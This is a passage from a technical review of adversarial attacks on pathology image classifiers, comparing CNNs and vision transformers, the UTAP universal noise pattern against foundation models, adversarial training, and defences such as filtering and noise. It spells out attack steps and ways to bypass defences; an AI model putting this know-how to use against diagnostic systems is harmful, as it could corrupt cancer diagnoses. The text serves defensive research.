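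The first two rows bear on the question Mahmood and colleagues left open. Perturbations from the CNN and the transformer were about equally successful against the two CNN targets, but against the transformer target, those from the transformer were 4.5 times as successful. Transformers therefore do not resist all transferred perturbations at this budget. VGG-19's perturbations seem to lack something that the Large transformer responds to, while DeiT's seem to contain what CNNs respond to. This would fit the frequency results if transformer perturbations disturb broad structure as well as fine detail, though neither group tested that. VGG-19 and DeiT also differ in age and training, so this one pair of surrogates cannot show that convolution is the cause.

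The lower rows largely support Naseer and colleagues on transfer out of transformers. Adding random transformations of the image at each step further raised the transfer rate from DeiT-B to ResNet-152, to 84.9%. Part of the overall gain may come from the refinement module, whose convolutions make the surrogate more like a CNN. But self-ensemble, which has no convolutions, added almost 10 percentage points on its own.

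The method does not improve the transfer of perturbations made on CNNs. With random transformations, perturbations made on VGG-19 still fooled the Large transformer on only 16.9% of photographs. Some of the figures for CNN surrogates also look unreliable. Six of VGG-19's nine fooling rates are identical to the second decimal under FGSM and PGD, which is probably a copying error. The MIM results in the table show no such repetition.

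*Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers* (2021) raises two practical objections: many transformers have too few class tokens to build the ensemble, and refinement requires slow training on ImageNet. A pathology foundation model also comes without a classifier for its class tokens, so an attack on it has to target the features themselves.

### Using both kinds of network as a defence

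If perturbations transfer poorly, a system could defend itself by picking at random between a convolutional network and a transformer for each image. Mahmood and colleagues tested this with a Large transformer and a large BiT, which is convolutional. A perturbation computed on the transformer alone fools the transformer every time and fools BiT on 26.3% of ImageNet photographs, so it should fool the system on an average of (100 + 26.3)/2 = 63.15% of photographs.

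An attacker who has both sets of weights can do better by following a blend of the two gradients:

G = α₁ · ∇ₓL(CNN) + α₂ · φ ⊙ ∇ₓL(ViT)

Here α₁ and α₂ set the balance between the networks, and φ is a map of the transformer's attention to each part of the image, multiplied in pixel by pixel (⊙). This attack succeeded on 91.8% of ImageNet photographs and 74.0% of CIFAR-10 photographs, which are very small. The pair therefore offers little protection once an attacker knows its weights.

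The pair did much better against attackers without access to its weights. Under RayS, a query attack that uses only the predicted class, the pair was 32.1 percentage points more accurate than a single network on ImageNet and 66.5 points more accurate on CIFAR-10. Against a transfer attack whose surrogate was trained on the pair's outputs for the whole training set, the pair kept 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10, 26.2 points more than a single network.

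The RayS result may overstate the robustness gained by choosing a network at random. The attack compares the predictions from successive queries, and the random choice makes them inconsistent. An attacker who expected this could repeat each query until both networks had returned a prediction.

Even so, the experiment shows a drawback of the advice to move all of computational pathology to transformers. Anyone can download a pathology foundation model, usually a transformer, and use it as a surrogate. If pathology products were also transformers, the surrogate and target would usually belong to the same family, where Mahmood and colleagues found that attacks transfer most.

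### What the 2022 pathology study tested

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues write that transformers are more robust to "white- and black-box attacks", but the only attack they label black-box, Square Attack, works by querying the target model. Their article describes no test that applied the ResNet's perturbations to the transformer, or the reverse, so it doesn't show how either model would hold up against an attacker who can only develop perturbations on a surrogate model.

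The article cites Mahmood and colleagues among studies that had "described improved robustness" of transformers, but they concluded that transformers were just as vulnerable to white-box attacks as CNNs. In their ImageNet tests, PGD reduced the accuracy of all seven networks to zero. The two studies are compatible because Mahmood and colleagues allowed about 40 times as much change per pixel as the largest of the three small attack budgets in the kidney study. Still, the earlier work is weak support for calling transformers inherently robust.

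### One pattern against seven foundation models

The clearest evidence that attacks transfer in pathology comes from Wang and colleagues' universal and transferable adversarial perturbation (UTAP), a fixed noise pattern.

An ordinary attack tries to make a classifier give the wrong label. UTAP tries to make the foundation model describe an altered tile as differently as possible from the original. Let f(x) be the feature vector that the model computes for tile x, and p the pattern. The attack minimises the cosine similarity

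cos = f(x) · f(x + p) / (‖f(x)‖ · ‖f(x + p)‖)

averaged over the training tiles, with no value of p larger than 20 grey levels. A similarity of 1 means that the two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are unrelated and −1 that they are opposed. Since the formula contains no diagnosis, the attacker does not need to know what a hospital will use the features for.

Wang and colleagues computed their main pattern on UNI2-h with 900 tiles of colorectal tissue, 100 from each of nine tissue classes. The pattern starts at zero. For each batch of five tiles, the program goes through these steps:

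1. It divides the pattern into 256 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and keeps a random 130 of them.
2. It adds the kept squares to the tiles and passes the original and altered tiles through UNI2-h.
3. It computes the gradient of the similarity with respect to the pattern, leaving out the part of the gradient that passes through self-attention.
4. It moves the pattern by about 0.11 grey levels in the direction that lowers the similarity, and cuts off any value beyond 20.

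Ten passes through the tiles make 1,800 such updates, which took about 13 minutes on one graphics card. Using all 100,000 available tiles instead of 900 brought no significant improvement.

The random squares and the omission in step 3, which comes from *Towards Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers*, both keep the pattern from fitting UNI2-h too closely. When Wang and colleagues removed both, the attack did more damage to UNI2-h and less to other models. Transfer was poorest when they removed only the random squares. Larger steps always did more damage to UNI2-h, but damage to other models peaked at an intermediate step size. Replacing cosine similarity with the usual classification loss made the attack transfer less well to every other foundation model.

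To test the pattern, Wang and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier on each model's features for clean tiles, then added the full pattern to 7,180 tiles from 50 other patients. UNI2-h's accuracy fell from 97.37% to 12.27%, barely above the 11.1% expected from guessing among nine classes. Virchow2 fell to 25.52%, Virchow to 24.5%, and Prov-GigaPath from 96.42% to 48.69%. The other three targets, H-optimus-0, H-optimus-1 and H0-mini, also lost accuracy. The team then made a pattern on each of the seven models, and each one transferred to the other six.

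Some of the differences between targets may be due to how similar their designs are to that of UNI2-h. Virchow and Virchow2, which have the same size and patch width as UNI2-h, had the largest drops in performance among the targets with published figures. The performance of CONCH, a smaller transformer with 16-pixel patches, fell only from 95.6% to 78.9%.

This order is nearly the reverse of the order in the THUNDER benchmark, where Marza and colleagues attacked each model using its own gradients. At their middle perturbation budget, Virchow2's performance dropped the least of all 23 models, and CONCH was among the more vulnerable. The budgets differ too much to compare the results directly, but a model can evidently resist a white-box attack well and still be fooled by a pattern made on a closely related model.

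Wang and colleagues also had the program switch between several source models every eight updates. With more source models, the pattern damaged unseen models more evenly but damaged each source model less. All the source models came from the same seven transformers, so this experiment does not show whether adding a CNN would produce a pattern that works equally well on both families.

### From transformers to two pathology CNNs

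The 2026 version of the study adds two CNNs, KimiaNet and CSCO, as targets. Wang and colleagues applied the UNI2-h pattern to them unchanged and tested it on several datasets, including LC25000, which contains lung and colon tissue, and tiles of six tumour types from TCGA.

Raw drops in accuracy are hard to compare across these collections, because guessing scores 20% on the five classes of LC25000 but only 11.1% on the nine classes of colorectal tissue. A fairer measure is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives the attack:

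share kept = (accuracy after − chance) / (accuracy before − chance)

Prov-GigaPath kept (48.69 − 11.11)/(96.42 − 11.11) = 44% of its above-chance accuracy on colorectal tissue, and KimiaNet kept (46.89 − 20)/(92.75 − 20) = 37% on LC25000. Prov-GigaPath therefore lost a smaller share of its above-chance accuracy, although its raw drop was slightly larger, at 47.7 percentage points compared with 45.9 for KimiaNet.

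| Target | Kind | Tissue | Before | After | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h (source) | transformer | colorectal, 9 classes | 97.37% | 12.27% | 1% |
| Virchow2 | transformer | colorectal, 9 classes | 97.23% | 25.52% | 17% |
| Prov-GigaPath | transformer | colorectal, 9 classes | 96.42% | 48.69% | 44% |
| KimiaNet | CNN | LC25000, 5 classes | 92.75% | 46.89% | 37% |
| CSCO | CNN | LC25000, 5 classes | 83.14% | 20.01% | 0% |
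| KimiaNet | CNN | TCGA, 6 classes | 87.21% | 57.51% | 58% |
| CSCO | CNN | TCGA, 6 classes | 51.03% | 11.59% | −15% |

CSCO's 20.01% on LC25000 is almost exactly what a classifier would score by giving every tile the same label, if the five classes are equally common. CSCO did worse than guessing on TCGA.

The rescaling corrects for the number of classes but not for the difficulty of the tissue. The TCGA tiles allow a more direct comparison because Wang and colleagues used the same pattern on both kinds of network there. The transformers lost between 16.1 and 51.6 percentage points, and KimiaNet and CSCO fell within that range, losing 29.7 and 39.4. On this evidence, the attack did not obviously weaken when it was transferred from one family to the other. In the 2025 version by Wang and colleagues, all the transformers dropped by about 20% on six TCGA classes, so the size of the effect may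 depend on details that changed between versions.

The two CNNs differ from each other about as much as the transformers do. KimiaNet is a DenseNet, a CNN in which layers receive the outputs of many earlier layers, and its developers trained it on TCGA slides. That training may be one reason it was more robust on TCGA than on LC25000. The article describes CSCO only as a CNN-based pathology model and cites a review of decision-support software for it. Too little is known about CSCO's training to explain why it collapsed when KimiaNet did not.

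### Noise, nuclei and patch borders

Any noise of up to 20 grey levels might disturb a network, so Wang and colleagues also tested random noise drawn uniformly from −20 to 20. It had a negligible effect on the foundation models, so the structure of the UTAP pattern must cause most of the damage to them. The control is a little weak, because many values in the UTAP pattern lie at or near the limit of 20, while uniform noise has a root-mean-square size of only 11.5. Noise that took the value 20 or −20 at random would match the pattern better.

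The article reports this control for the foundation models but not for KimiaNet or CSCO. CNNs tend to depend more on fine detail than transformers do, so strong random noise could hurt them more. Part of their drop in performance may therefore not come from weaknesses they share with UNI2-h.

FGSM is also a weak baseline for UTAP. It lowered UNI2-h's accuracy to 67.2% and Virchow2's to 70.5%, against 12.3% and 25.5% for UTAP. That is a large advantage, especially since FGSM computes a new perturbation for every tile while UTAP reuses one. But FGSM takes a single step and is the weakest of the common attacks. It also lost very little effectiveness when transferred from UNI2-h to Virchow2. MIM with random transformations, which Naseer and colleagues had already used in 2021, would have been a stronger baseline.

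When magnified, the pattern contains small dark structures that resemble scattered cell nuclei, arranged on a visible grid. Wang and colleagues think these structures appear because nuclei are important in diagnosis. Every pathology model learns to attend to nuclei, so false ones can disrupt all the models. They attribute the grid to the 14-pixel patches of UNI2-h.

If the explanation is right, nuclei are an example of the shared features that make transfer possible, and they would account for the damage to CNNs, which have no patches but rely on nuclei as much as transformers do. The attack worked less well on smooth muscle, a result that fits the explanation less directly. Wang and colleagues attribute the weaker effect to the tissue's even texture, which they say is hard to disrupt with high-frequency noise.

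Nobody has yet tested the effects of the pattern's grid and its nuclei separately. One way would be to shift the whole pattern by seven pixels, which moves the grid to the middle of the patches but leaves the nuclei intact. If the grid matters, the shifted pattern should do less harm to Virchow2 and about the same harm to KimiaNet. Scrambling the pixels within each 14-pixel square would destroy the nuclei but keep the borders between squares. If the nuclei matter, both networks should recover.

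### The tests still needed

The UTAP results cover transfer from transformers to CNNs but not from CNNs to transformers, the direction in which transfer was weakest on photographs. If the same holds for tissue, transformers would be protected from attackers who have only a CNN. That protection would matter little in practice while strong transformers are free to download, but it would be evidence that the two families process tissue images differently.

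The evidence on perturbation size also has a gap. Wang and colleagues found that the accuracy of all seven transformers fell further as the budget grew, but the CNN results are for 20 grey levels. The 2022 study used at most 0.38 grey levels in its main experiments. If transfer needs about ten times the white-box budget, as in the example with 55% agreement, perturbations that small would rarely transfer in either direction. The range from 1 to 8 grey levels matters most here too.

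UNI2-h, KimiaNet and CSCO also learned from different slides by different methods, so a difference in transfer between them could come from the data as easily as from the architecture. The kidney networks of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues come closer to a controlled test, despite their different pretraining. The group had already perturbed the same 450 tiles against each network, so to measure transfer they would only need to run each network's perturbed tiles through the other two, a total of 2,700 classifications for each attack and budget. The small budgets would probably show little, but at the speeds the group reported, making new perturbations of 1 to 8 grey levels with PGD would take only a few hours of computing.

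## Whether adversarial training removes the difference

Most of the networks compared so far learned only from unaltered images. In adversarial training, developers attack a network while they train it, so that it learns to classify perturbed images correctly. If this training makes a CNN as robust as a transformer, the results of Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues are a reason to train CNNs differently, but not necessarily to replace them.

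### Training against an attacker

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the loss small even after an attacker has done the worst that the budget allows:

minimise over θ the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over δ with |δᵢ| ≤ ε ]

This is a minimax problem, with a maximisation inside a minimisation. Nobody can solve the maximisation exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For each batch of images, the program runs PGD against the current weights and then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. It computes new perturbations for the next batch using the updated weights, so the network cannot just memorise a fixed set.

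Each PGD step needs its own gradient computation. With ten steps, every update takes eleven gradient computations instead of one, so a one-day training run takes about eleven days.

Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, probably because the network has to give up cues that are useful but easy to alter. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026), in *SORA*, measured this loss on PathMNIST, a benchmark of small pathology images, with an attack budget of 8 grey levels. An ordinarily trained PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet, classified 88.2% of images correctly when they were clean and 0.5% under AutoAttack. Two-step PGD training changed these figures to 83.5% and 40.8%, and ten-step PGD training to 77.6% and 50.7%.

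Training with single-step FGSM takes less computation but can fail badly. When trained this way, the same network reached 80.8% accuracy on images attacked with FGSM, 36.5% on clean images and 0.4% under AutoAttack. It had learned to handle the perturbation used in training and almost nothing else, which is known as catastrophic overfitting. Teymourian and colleagues propose SORA, which varies the size of the single step according to the curvature of the loss. SORA reached 35.5% under AutoAttack with little extra computation.

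### The adversarially trained kidney and stomach networks

Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained their networks on tiles attacked with PGD at ε = 0.0015, the largest of their three small budgets. The table gives the mean AUROC per patient for these networks.

| ε at test time | ResNet, kidney | ViT, kidney | ResNet, stomach | ViT, stomach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no attack | 0.954 | 0.938 | 0.754 | 0.737 |
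| 0.00025 | 0.951 | 0.932 | 0.731 | 0.724 |
| 0.00075 | 0.944 | 0.922 | 0.679 | 0.699 |
| 0.0015 | 0.932 | 0.906 | 0.595 | 0.657 |

On kidney cancer, the ResNet had a higher AUROC than the transformer at every attack strength. It also led without an attack, but the strongest attack widened the gap, lowering the ResNet's AUROC by 0.022 and the transformer's by 0.032. The lead is modest given that the transformer's AUROC under that attack had a standard deviation of 0.016 across the five runs.

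Comparing the adversarially trained ResNet with the ordinarily trained transformer matters more for the group's recommendation. The ResNet did better under all three attacks (0.932 versus 0.827 under the strongest), and its AUROC on clean slides was only 0.004 lower. A developer with a working ResNet for this task would have gained more robustness by retraining it adversarially than by replacing it with an ordinarily trained transformer.

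The results for stomach cancer, the harder task, are less favourable to the ResNet. Adversarial training raised the ResNet's AUROC under the strongest attack from 0.000 to 0.595, but the transformer did better at the two higher attack strengths and lost only half as much from its clean score. Architecture therefore still seems to matter on this task.

The group also tried dual batch normalisation on the ResNet. Batch normalisation rescales a layer's outputs using their mean and spread over a batch of images. The dual version keeps separate statistics for clean and attacked images, because the two produce different outputs. Dual batch normalisation protected the ResNet well, but no better than adversarial training alone.

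### Why the tile results favour the transformer

The kidney result is reversed when measured on single tiles. The next table gives the share of the 450 tiles whose predicted class changed, before and after adversarial training. AdvDrop's settings use a separate scale.

| Attack | Strength | ResNet | BiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.0015 | 50.2% → 6.7% | 45.6% → 20.4% | 14.4% → 3.8% |
| Square | 0.0015 | 24.0% → 2.0% | 15.8% → 7.6% | 3.1% → 0.9% |
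| AutoAttack | 0.0015 | 48.7% → 6.9% | 56.9% → 41.6% | 13.3% → 3.8% |
| PGD | 0.1 | 64.0% → 72.4% | 63.3% → 55.1% | 60.9% → 60.7% |
| AdvDrop | 20 | 68.7% → 68.9% | 63.1% → 41.8% | 61.6% → 58.2% |
| AdvDrop | 60 | 55.8% → 75.8% | 70.0% → 51.6% | 45.1% → 64.4% |

PGD at 0.0015 changed 6.67% of the ResNet's predictions and 3.78% of the transformer's, although the ResNet had the higher AUROC under the same attack. These results are compatible because an attack can change the order of the patients, and so the AUROC, without moving any tile across the cut-off.

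Suppose every tile from a patient with papillary cancer scores 0.9 for that subtype, every tile from a patient without it scores 0.7, and the cut-off is 0.5. If an attack changes these scores to 0.6 and 0.8 respectively, no tile crosses the cut-off, so the success rate is zero, but the patients' ranking reverses and the AUROC for this pair falls from 1 to 0. Conversely, if an attack lowers 40 of a patient's 100 tiles from 0.51 to 0.49, the success rate is 40% but the patient's average score falls by only 0.008. The attack may therefore have pushed more of the ResNet's borderline tiles across the cut-off while shifting the transformer's scores more widely.

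Chance may also contribute. The two rates correspond to 30 and 17 tiles, a difference of about two standard errors if all 450 tiles are treated as independent. Tiles from the same patient are not independent, so the evidence for a difference is weaker than that. The AUROC is based on 249 patients and five training runs, and is closer to what a clinician would see.

After adversarial training, attacks succeeded less often against the transformer than against the ResNet in 17 of the 23 tests in the article's table. The article gives this count as 9 of 24, but 9 is the number of tests in which the transformer was the best of all three networks. The transformer therefore kept more of an advantage on tiles than the article states, though the margin shrank to a few percentage points at the small attack budgets.

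Adversarial training helped BiT, the larger CNN, much less. AutoAttack at 0.0015 still changed 41.6% of its predictions, so the ResNet now differed from BiT by 35 percentage points and from the transformer by three.

### Attacks that the training did not cover

The kidney results only partly support the group's objection that developers must know the type of attack in advance. Training the ResNet with PGD also made it far more resistant to FGSM, FAB, Square Attack and AutoAttack. These attacks use different methods, but all have the same limit on how much they can change each pixel.

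Protection failed outside that limit. At ε = 0.1, about 67 times the limit used in training, PGD succeeded against the ResNet more often than it had before adversarial training. AdvDrop, which does not limit the change to each pixel, also became more effective against both the ResNet and the transformer at its two higher settings. A developer therefore needs to anticipate the kind and size of the change to the image, but not the algorithm that computes it.

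Patch-Fool, which concentrates its changes on single patches, is another such case. Fu and colleagues adversarially trained a tiny DeiT and a ResNet-18 on photographs with budgets of 2 and 4 grey levels. Both became more robust to Patch-Fool, but less so than to PGD, and the DeiT remained more vulnerable to Patch-Fool than the ResNet-18.

### Training at 8 grey levels

The kidney networks were trained against changes of less than half a grey level. The PathMNIST experiments include changes large enough to store in an image file, as well as a small transformer. The table compares ordinary training with two-step PGD training.

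| Network | Clean, ordinary | Clean, adversarial | AutoAttack, ordinary | AutoAttack, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 88.2% | 83.5% | 0.5% | 40.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 87.3% | 82.8% | 0.9% | 42.4% |
| WideResNet-28 | 89.5% | 84.1% | 1.6% | 38.7% |
| SENet-18 | 85.8% | 82.4% | 0.1% | 43.5% |
| ViT-Small | 80.9% | 74.3% | 0.5% | 43.1% |

Without adversarial training, AutoAttack defeated all five networks. With adversarial training, the transformer's accuracy under attack was within the four CNNs' range. Because it was the least accurate on clean images, it kept a larger share of its correct predictions (58%, against 46% to 53% for the CNNs). Teymourian and colleagues do not present this as a full comparison of architectures, since transformers usually do poorly on such small datasets.

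The ranking also depends on the training method. With SORA, the transformer reached only 25.7% under AutoAttack, while the CNNs reached 31.7% to 38.9%. On PathMNIST, the transformer trained with FGSM showed catastrophic overfitting, scoring 82.4% under FGSM but 8.0% under AutoAttack. Teymourian and colleagues suggest, however, that transformers are less prone to this problem, and their results on ordinary photographs fit this.

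Results on photographs are also mixed. *RobustART* (2021), a benchmark of architectures and training methods, found that transformers gained more robustness than CNNs from adversarial training and lost less clean accuracy. In the kidney study, however, the transformer lost more, with its AUROC falling by 0.020 against 0.006 for the ResNet. Bai and colleagues found no difference in robustness once their ResNet used the smoother GELU activation. The two families can also behave alike in theory. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026) proved in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* that simplified transformers can fit the training data almost perfectly under adversarial training and still generalise, which was previously known only for CNNs.

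Adversarially trained transformers depend heavily on pretraining. *MIMIR* (2023), a paper on pretraining robust transformers, cites robust accuracy below 30% for a Base-size transformer trained adversarially without pretraining. It also lists an earlier small transformer that reached 44.0% on ImageNet under AutoAttack, with a budget of 4 grey levels, after pretraining and 300 epochs of training. Bai and colleagues trained a transformer of about the same size for 100 epochs without pretraining, and it reached 35.5%. The test images differ, but the two transformers are so similar that the 8.5-point gap is hard to attribute to architecture.

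### Adversarial training on tiles, slides and patients

The methods above need a label for every training image. *Hierarchical Self-Supervised Adversarial Training for Robust Vision Models in Histopathology* (Malik, Kunhimon and colleagues, 2025) presents HSAT, a method that uses relationships between tiles instead of diagnoses. HSAT uses contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to related images and different features to unrelated ones. Tiles can be related at three levels: they can be altered copies of the same tile, come from the same slide, or come from the same patient.

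For tile i, let zᵢ be its feature vector and H the set of its relatives at one level. The loss at that level is

Lᵢ = −(1/|H|) · Σₕ log [ exp(zᵢ · zₕ/τ) / Σₚ exp(zᵢ · zₚ/τ) ]

where h runs over the relatives, p over all other tiles in the batch, and the constant τ sets how sharply the loss separates similar from dissimilar tiles. The loss is small when a tile's features are closer to those of its relatives than to the rest. In each update, five-step PGD changes the tiles by up to 8 grey levels to increase the sum of the three losses, pushing a tile away from its own copies, its slide and its patient at once. The network then learns to reduce that sum.

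Malik and colleagues used OpenSRH, a collection of brain tumour images in seven classes from 303 patients. They trained on about 229,000 tiles from 243 patients and tested on about 56,000 tiles from the other 60. The images come from stimulated Raman microscopy, which does not require the usual H&E staining, so the results may not carry over fully to ordinary slides. The group classified each tile by comparing its features with those of the nearest training tiles. The table gives accuracy under ten-step PGD for networks that started from ImageNet weights.

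| Network and training | Tile, clean | Tile, 4 levels | Tile, 8 levels | Patient, clean | Patient, 4 levels | Patient, 8 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, no attacks | 80.1% | 23.6% | 13.1% | 86.7% | 31.7% | 11.7% |
| ResNet-50, tile level only | 50.8% | 51.1% | 50.3% | 58.3% | 60.3% | 60.1% |
| ResNet-50, HSAT | 66.5% | 64.1% | 57.0% | 78.3% | 75.0% | 70.0% |
| WideResNet-50, no attacks | 79.2% | 32.3% | 20.9% | 85.0% | 41.7% | 23.3% |
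| WideResNet-50, HSAT | 68.4% | 60.5% | 53.1% | 80.0% | 76.7% | 66.7% |

Under attacks of 8 grey levels, the ResNet trained with HSAT classified 42 of the 60 patients correctly, compared with 7 for the one trained without attacks. On clean images, it classified 47 correctly, compared with 52. HSAT's slide and patient levels mainly reduced the loss of accuracy on clean images. Adversarial training on tiles alone was almost as robust but left clean tile accuracy at 50.8%.

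The attack was probably not the strongest available. It was designed to move a tile's features away from their original position, without aiming at a wrong class. The network trained on tiles alone was slightly more accurate under some attacks than on clean images. AutoAttack, or a version of PGD aimed at the classification itself, might lower the accuracies. Under three attacks at 4 grey levels, the HSAT ResNet and another version of it, trained from random weights, have the same tile results to two decimal places. That is probably a copying error, so the results at 8 grey levels are safer to use.

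The group then tested how well attacks transfer between five networks. The next table gives the drop in tile accuracy, in percentage points, under PGD at 8 grey levels. The attack is white-box where the surrogate and target are the same network.

| Surrogate | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, HSAT | WideResNet-50 | WideResNet-50, HSAT | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.8 | 1.4 | 35.6 | 2.5 | 39.5 |
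| ResNet-50, HSAT | 20.5 | 9.5 | 20.6 | 4.8 | 23.7 |
| WideResNet-50 | 32.2 | 1.6 | 58.5 | 2.4 | 35.7 |
| WideResNet-50, HSAT | 20.1 | 3.6 | 20.2 | 15.3 | 23.9 |
| ResNet-101 | 54.1 | 2.6 | 52.5 | 3.5 | 70.5 |

Transferred attacks lowered performance by about 31 to 32 points on average in networks trained without attacks, and by 2 to 3 points in those trained with HSAT. Attacks on HSAT networks were most effective when the surrogate was also trained with HSAT, but even then the loss was below 5 points.

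Malik and colleagues did not use a transformer as either surrogate or target, so their results cannot show which of the two families is more robust. The results show that CNNs can keep much of their accuracy at a budget 21 times the largest of the three small budgets in the kidney study.

### Cheaper defences for transformers

Adversarial training would multiply the already large amount of compute needed to train a pathology foundation model, so researchers have tried defences that leave the model's weights unchanged. Wang and colleagues tested several against UTAP, their fixed noise pattern.

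The first was a low-pass filter, which removes fine detail from a tile before the model processes it. It largely restored accuracy but blurred the tissue. The group expresses the blur as a reduction in numerical aperture, which measures how fine a detail a lens can resolve. The aperture falls to 0.123, 0.049 or 0.025, depending on the filter. For green light, the finest pattern that survives then repeats about every 4.5, 11 or 22 micrometres. Many nuclei are less than 10 micrometres wide, so the stronger filters erase much of what a pathologist looks for.

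The group then computed a new pattern with the filter included in the calculation, and accuracy again fell sharply in all seven foundation models with the filter still in place. Filtering has this weakness in general. If g is the filter and f the model, an attacker who expects the filter attacks f(g(x + δ)) instead of f(x + δ) and puts the perturbation δ into the frequencies that g lets through. The filter has to let some frequencies through because the model needs them for the diagnosis.

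Robustness tokens are extra learned vectors that join the patch vectors inside a transformer. Wang and colleagues trained a set for each model. Accuracy on clean tiles hardly changed, but the protection was poor:

| Model | UTAP, no defence | UTAP, with tokens |
|---|---|---|
| UNI2-h | 12.3% | 14.4% |
| Virchow | 24.5% | 19.9% |
| Prov-GigaPath | 48.7% | 9.96% |

Prov-GigaPath ended up below the 11.1% expected from guessing. Wang and colleagues suspect that the added parameters create weaknesses of their own.

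A separate network that detects attacked tiles worked better. The smaller of two versions recognised 99.66% of attacked tiles and wrongly flagged 1.31% of clean ones. On a slide with 10,000 clean tiles, that is about 131 false alarms, so a hospital would have to judge the slide by its total number of alarms. An attacker who knew the detector could also try to evade it, as with the filter.

Liu and colleagues' attack alters as little as one tile per slide. They added random noise of at most one grey level to every tile before three slide-level foundation models processed the tiles. The table shows the models' accuracy before the attack, under attack, and under attack with added noise.

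| Model | Lymph node metastases | Kidney cancer subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 95.3% → 58.6% → 95.6% | 90.0% → 52.9% → 89.4% |
| CHIEF | 84.3% → 56.2% → 86.6% | 96.4% → 90.2% → 95.5% |
| TITAN | 98.3% → 42.8% → 98.5% | 94.5% → 79.3% → 94.3% |

Under the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues, this recovery should not occur, because random noise mostly cancels out and leaves the effect of the perturbation in place. Since it did occur, the perturbations must have depended on exact pixel values. An attacker who expected the noise could average the gradient over many random draws and look for a perturbation that still works when noise is added. Liu and colleagues describe no test of this, so their result shows only that the noise, like the filter, stops an attacker who does not expect it.

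### Which lever is larger

Under the strongest small attack on the kidney cancer task, replacing an ordinarily trained ResNet with an ordinarily trained transformer raised the AUROC by 0.398, while training the ResNet adversarially raised it by 0.503. After adversarial training, switching to the transformer lowered the AUROC by 0.026. On PathMNIST at 8 grey levels, ordinarily trained networks of different architectures differed by less than 2 percentage points in accuracy under AutoAttack, while adversarial training added at least 37 points to each. Adversarial training therefore had a larger effect than architecture in both cases, and a much larger one for perturbations that an image file can store.

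Attempts to gain robustness from architecture alone have also been less consistent. Wasserman (2022), in *Adversarially Robust Medical Classification via Attentive Convolutional Neural Networks*, added an attention block to two CNNs for medical images outside pathology. The block made a ResNet-50 more robust on two of three tasks, but it barely changed the robustness of an InceptionResNetV2 on two tasks and clearly reduced it on the third. In *Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging* (2026), all the compact models tested performed much worse under FGSM and PGD attacks. A small transformer ranked first under FGSM, and a model without a transformer ranked first under PGD.

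The choice of architecture still matters in practice to hospitals, because they cannot adversarially train a model that a supplier has already built. The stomach results also suggest that a transformer architecture and adversarial training can each add robustness, since the most robust network in those tests was an adversarially trained transformer. The obstacle for suppliers of foundation models is the extra computation. Even the two-step PGD training used on PathMNIST takes three gradient computations per update instead of one. Wang and colleagues propose adding ready-made UTAP patterns to the training images, which would take less computation, but they have not reported a test of this.

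## Stain variation as natural shift and as attack

Adversarial training protects a network mainly against the kind of change it was trained on, usually faint pixel noise. Pathology images also vary much more than this without any attacker, because two laboratories rarely stain the same tissue in the same colours. An attacker can imitate these differences and choose the stain change that does the most harm.

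Slide colours differ in routine practice because laboratories buy dyes of different composition, leave slides in them for different lengths of time and wait longer or shorter between steps. Thicker sections take up more dye and look darker. Scanners add further differences in brightness, sharpness, compression and colour rendering.

### Colour as absorbed light

A dye colours a slide by removing light. If one layer of dye lets half the light through, two layers let a quarter through, so brightness falls exponentially with the amount of dye. Taking the logarithm turns these multiplications into sums. For light of intensity I₀ entering the tissue and I leaving it, the optical density is

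OD = −log₁₀(I / I₀)

The optical density of an H&E-stained pixel is then a sum over the two dyes, in each colour channel c:

OD_c = h · H_c + e · E_c

H and E are the stain colours, each given as three numbers for how strongly the dye absorbs red, green and blue light. The stain amounts, h and e, vary from pixel to pixel. The model is approximate because cameras record broad bands of colour and scanner software adjusts the image, but it separates the dye's colour from the amount of dye in the tissue.

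Macenko normalisation, published in 2009, uses this model to recolour a slide so that it resembles a chosen reference slide:

1. The software converts every pixel to optical density and discards pixels with almost no stain.
2. It finds the plane that best fits the remaining pixels, since mixtures of two stains should lie in one plane.
3. It measures each pixel's angle within this plane and takes the directions near the two extremes as the stain colours. Pixels there contain almost only one dye.
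4. It calculates h and e for each pixel by least squares.
5. It rescales both amounts so that their 99th percentiles match the reference, swaps in the reference's stain colours and converts the result back to brightness.

Take a purple pixel with the values 99, 49 and 158, and let I₀ be 255. The stain colours below are realistic but invented.

| | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel before | 99 | 49 | 158 |
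| Optical density before | 0.411 | 0.716 | 0.208 |
| Haematoxylin, this slide | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| Eosin, this slide | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Haematoxylin, reference | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.37 |
| Eosin, reference | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.30 |
| Optical density after | 0.315 | 0.755 | 0.305 |
| Pixel after | 123 | 45 | 126 |

Least squares gives a haematoxylin amount of h = 0.60 and an eosin amount of e = 0.30. Suppose the 99th percentile of haematoxylin is 1.2 on this slide and 1.0 on the reference, and that of eosin is 0.6 on this slide and 0.8 on the reference. Scaling each amount by the ratio of the reference percentile to this slide's percentile gives 0.60 × 1.0/1.2 = 0.50 for haematoxylin and 0.30 × 0.8/0.6 = 0.40 for eosin. The new red density is 0.50 × 0.55 + 0.40 × 0.10 = 0.315, which corresponds to a red value of 123. The pixel is now pinker, as it might have looked in the reference laboratory.

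### What normalisation does to a perturbation

If the attacker changes the tile after normalisation, the perturbation reaches the network unchanged. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues normalised their kidney and stomach tiles during preparation, so they probably attacked the tiles after normalisation.

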